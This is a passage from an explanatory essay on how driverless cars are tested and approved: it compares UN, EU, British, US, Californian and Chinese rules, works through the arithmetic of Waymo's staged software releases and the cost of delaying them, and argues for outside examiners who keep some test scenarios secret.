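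The valet parking rules come closest to a public test battery with an outside examiner. They list test scenarios, such as an object lying just beyond a bend or at the foot of a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand additional scenarios. The car must avoid colliding with anything in or crossing its path. This standard is stricter than human performance but realistic at parking speed. However, the manufacturer specifies the smallest road user that the system can detect, and the tests use an object of that size. If the authority accepts too large an object, it won't learn from the tests whether the car stops for a toddler.

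Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It leaves the tests to later regulations. In 2025 the government said it planned to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

US federal law relies mainly on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles, and on crash reports, investigations and recalls after release. The US vote for the UN rules doesn't by itself make them American law. California also requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and serving the public. The state can restrict a permit after incidents, as it did with the freeway ban.

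China plans mandatory national standards. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that they will set detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026), published on the state-run site China.org.cn, adds that drafting was complete in June and the standard was awaiting approval. It will include standardised test scenarios, which would make it more prescriptive than the UN regulation.

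| Rules | Are scenario tests compulsory? | Who runs them | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Yes, from its expected start in January 2027 | Manufacturer, with checks by assessors | Approval authority and its assessors |
| EU | Yes | Manufacturer and the authority's technical service | Approval authority and its technical service |
| Britain | Regulations under the Act will decide | Regulations will decide | Regulations will decide |
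| US federal | No | Manufacturer, if it chooses | The company, and NHTSA if it investigates |
| California | The developer has to test, but no public battery exists | Developer | State regulators, from what the developer submits |
| China | Planned | Xinhua gives no details | Xinhua gives no details |

None of these schemes gives the public the full test results by type of scenario. Residents of a city where driverless cars are about to start operating therefore have to trust either the company or an official who has seen its evidence.

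### Releasing in stages

Waymo's approval of a release also covers how it is deployed. Favarò and colleagues describe four limits the Safety Board can set: the conditions in which the new version may drive, how quickly it spreads through the fleet, the total miles it may cover, and how those miles are divided between cities. For example, if engineers are less sure how a version handles heavy rain, it might start in dry cities.

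Suppose a new version has a fault that causes a crash once in a million miles. On average, the first crash comes after the same number of miles whether the version starts on a few cars or the whole fleet, but a few cars take longer to drive them. Testers need about 3 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing a crash. Waymo's whole fleet drives that far in about five days, while 5% of the fleet would need 15 weeks.

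Releasing software to part of the fleet first reduces the number of crashes that follow the first one. If engineers need two weeks to understand that crash and withdraw the software, the full fleet would have about eight more crashes in the meantime, while 5% of the fleet would have an average of 0.4. Staging therefore works best for faults that appear fairly soon but take time to diagnose. It does little for very rare faults, which probably won't appear during the trial, or for seasonal ones, since a trial in July would encounter hardly any school buses.

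*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* argues that the company can manage these risks better than a carmaker because it owns the cars and its engineers can restrict the fleet at any time. That is a real advantage, but it depends on recognising the problem, and eight weeks passed between the first known school bus violation and the end of the software update. Pedestrians and other drivers also take part in these trials without having agreed to. A small first stage exposes fewer people but doesn't answer that objection.

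### The cost of waiting

Developers reply that delaying deployment also leads to injuries. Waymo's 2020 paper cites *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by the research institute RAND, which estimated that waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars would lead to many more deaths than allowing ones that are somewhat safer than human drivers.

Waymo's own record gives a rough idea of the effect. Its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than its human benchmark. At 4 million miles a week, stopping the whole fleet for a week would cause about 12 extra injury crashes if human drivers covered all those miles. They wouldn't need to replace the miles that Waymo's cars drive empty, so if half the miles carry no passenger, the figure falls to about five.

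Holding back a software update does much less harm than stopping the fleet, because the cars keep driving with the old version and the only loss is the difference in safety between the two versions. If the old version has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles and the new one has 0.6, a week's delay across the fleet leads to 0.4 more injury crashes. The argument that delay causes deaths is therefore a strong objection to banning cars that are already much safer than human drivers, but a weak objection to testing an update for a few more weeks. Before a company's first driverless release, the argument also depends on the car being safer than human drivers, which the tests are meant to establish.

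### Who should run the tests

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that testers should state what they are trying to show, define objective criteria and produce results that others can reproduce. A developer's private battery can have a stated aim and objective criteria, but outsiders cannot reproduce its results. Liu and colleagues at Michigan have proposed one form of outside examination, made up of two tests, and used it to find faults in Autoware.

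The usual objection to these tests is that developers would tune their cars to pass them. This is a serious problem with a fixed public list, although some tuning is welcome. A car that learns to wait for every school bus in the test has improved if it also waits for other buses. An examiner can check whether improvements carry over by keeping some scenarios secret. If a car passes 99% of the published scenarios and 80% of similar secret ones, its developer has mostly tuned it to the published ones. The examiner then needs new secret scenarios for the next attempt, because the developer will want to know what went wrong, and explaining this reveals the old ones.

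Companies also want to protect their test material. Waymo calls its specific scenarios and metrics proprietary, and they are expensive to build. Under the UN scheme, a company can show them to an authority without showing them to competitors. Authorities could also publish the number of failures in each scenario group, which would show the public whether a car does worse with cyclists or children while revealing little about how the company writes its tests.

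Cost is a better argument against having an outside examiner repeat the developer's whole battery than against outside testing in general. At 15 minutes each, 300 scenarios drawn at random would take about two working weeks on a track. If the car passed them all, the examiner could conclude from the rule of three, with about 95% confidence, that its failure rate on scenarios of that kind was below 1%. A track can't safely reproduce the most violent conflicts, so the examiner would also need access to a simulator. Since developers change their software often, the examiner would probably have to reserve full tests for major changes, such as removing the human driver or starting to drive on freeways, and accept the developer's results for the rest.

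In comments to the US government in 2021, Waymo proposed phased regulation, in which manufacturers would first certify their own detailed safety cases. Gatik, which develops driverless trucks, has committed to having outsiders assess its safety case. An assessor who only reads documents can notice that a claim has no evidence, but can miss a fault that the company's tests also missed. Finding such a fault requires testing the car in scenarios its developer didn't write.
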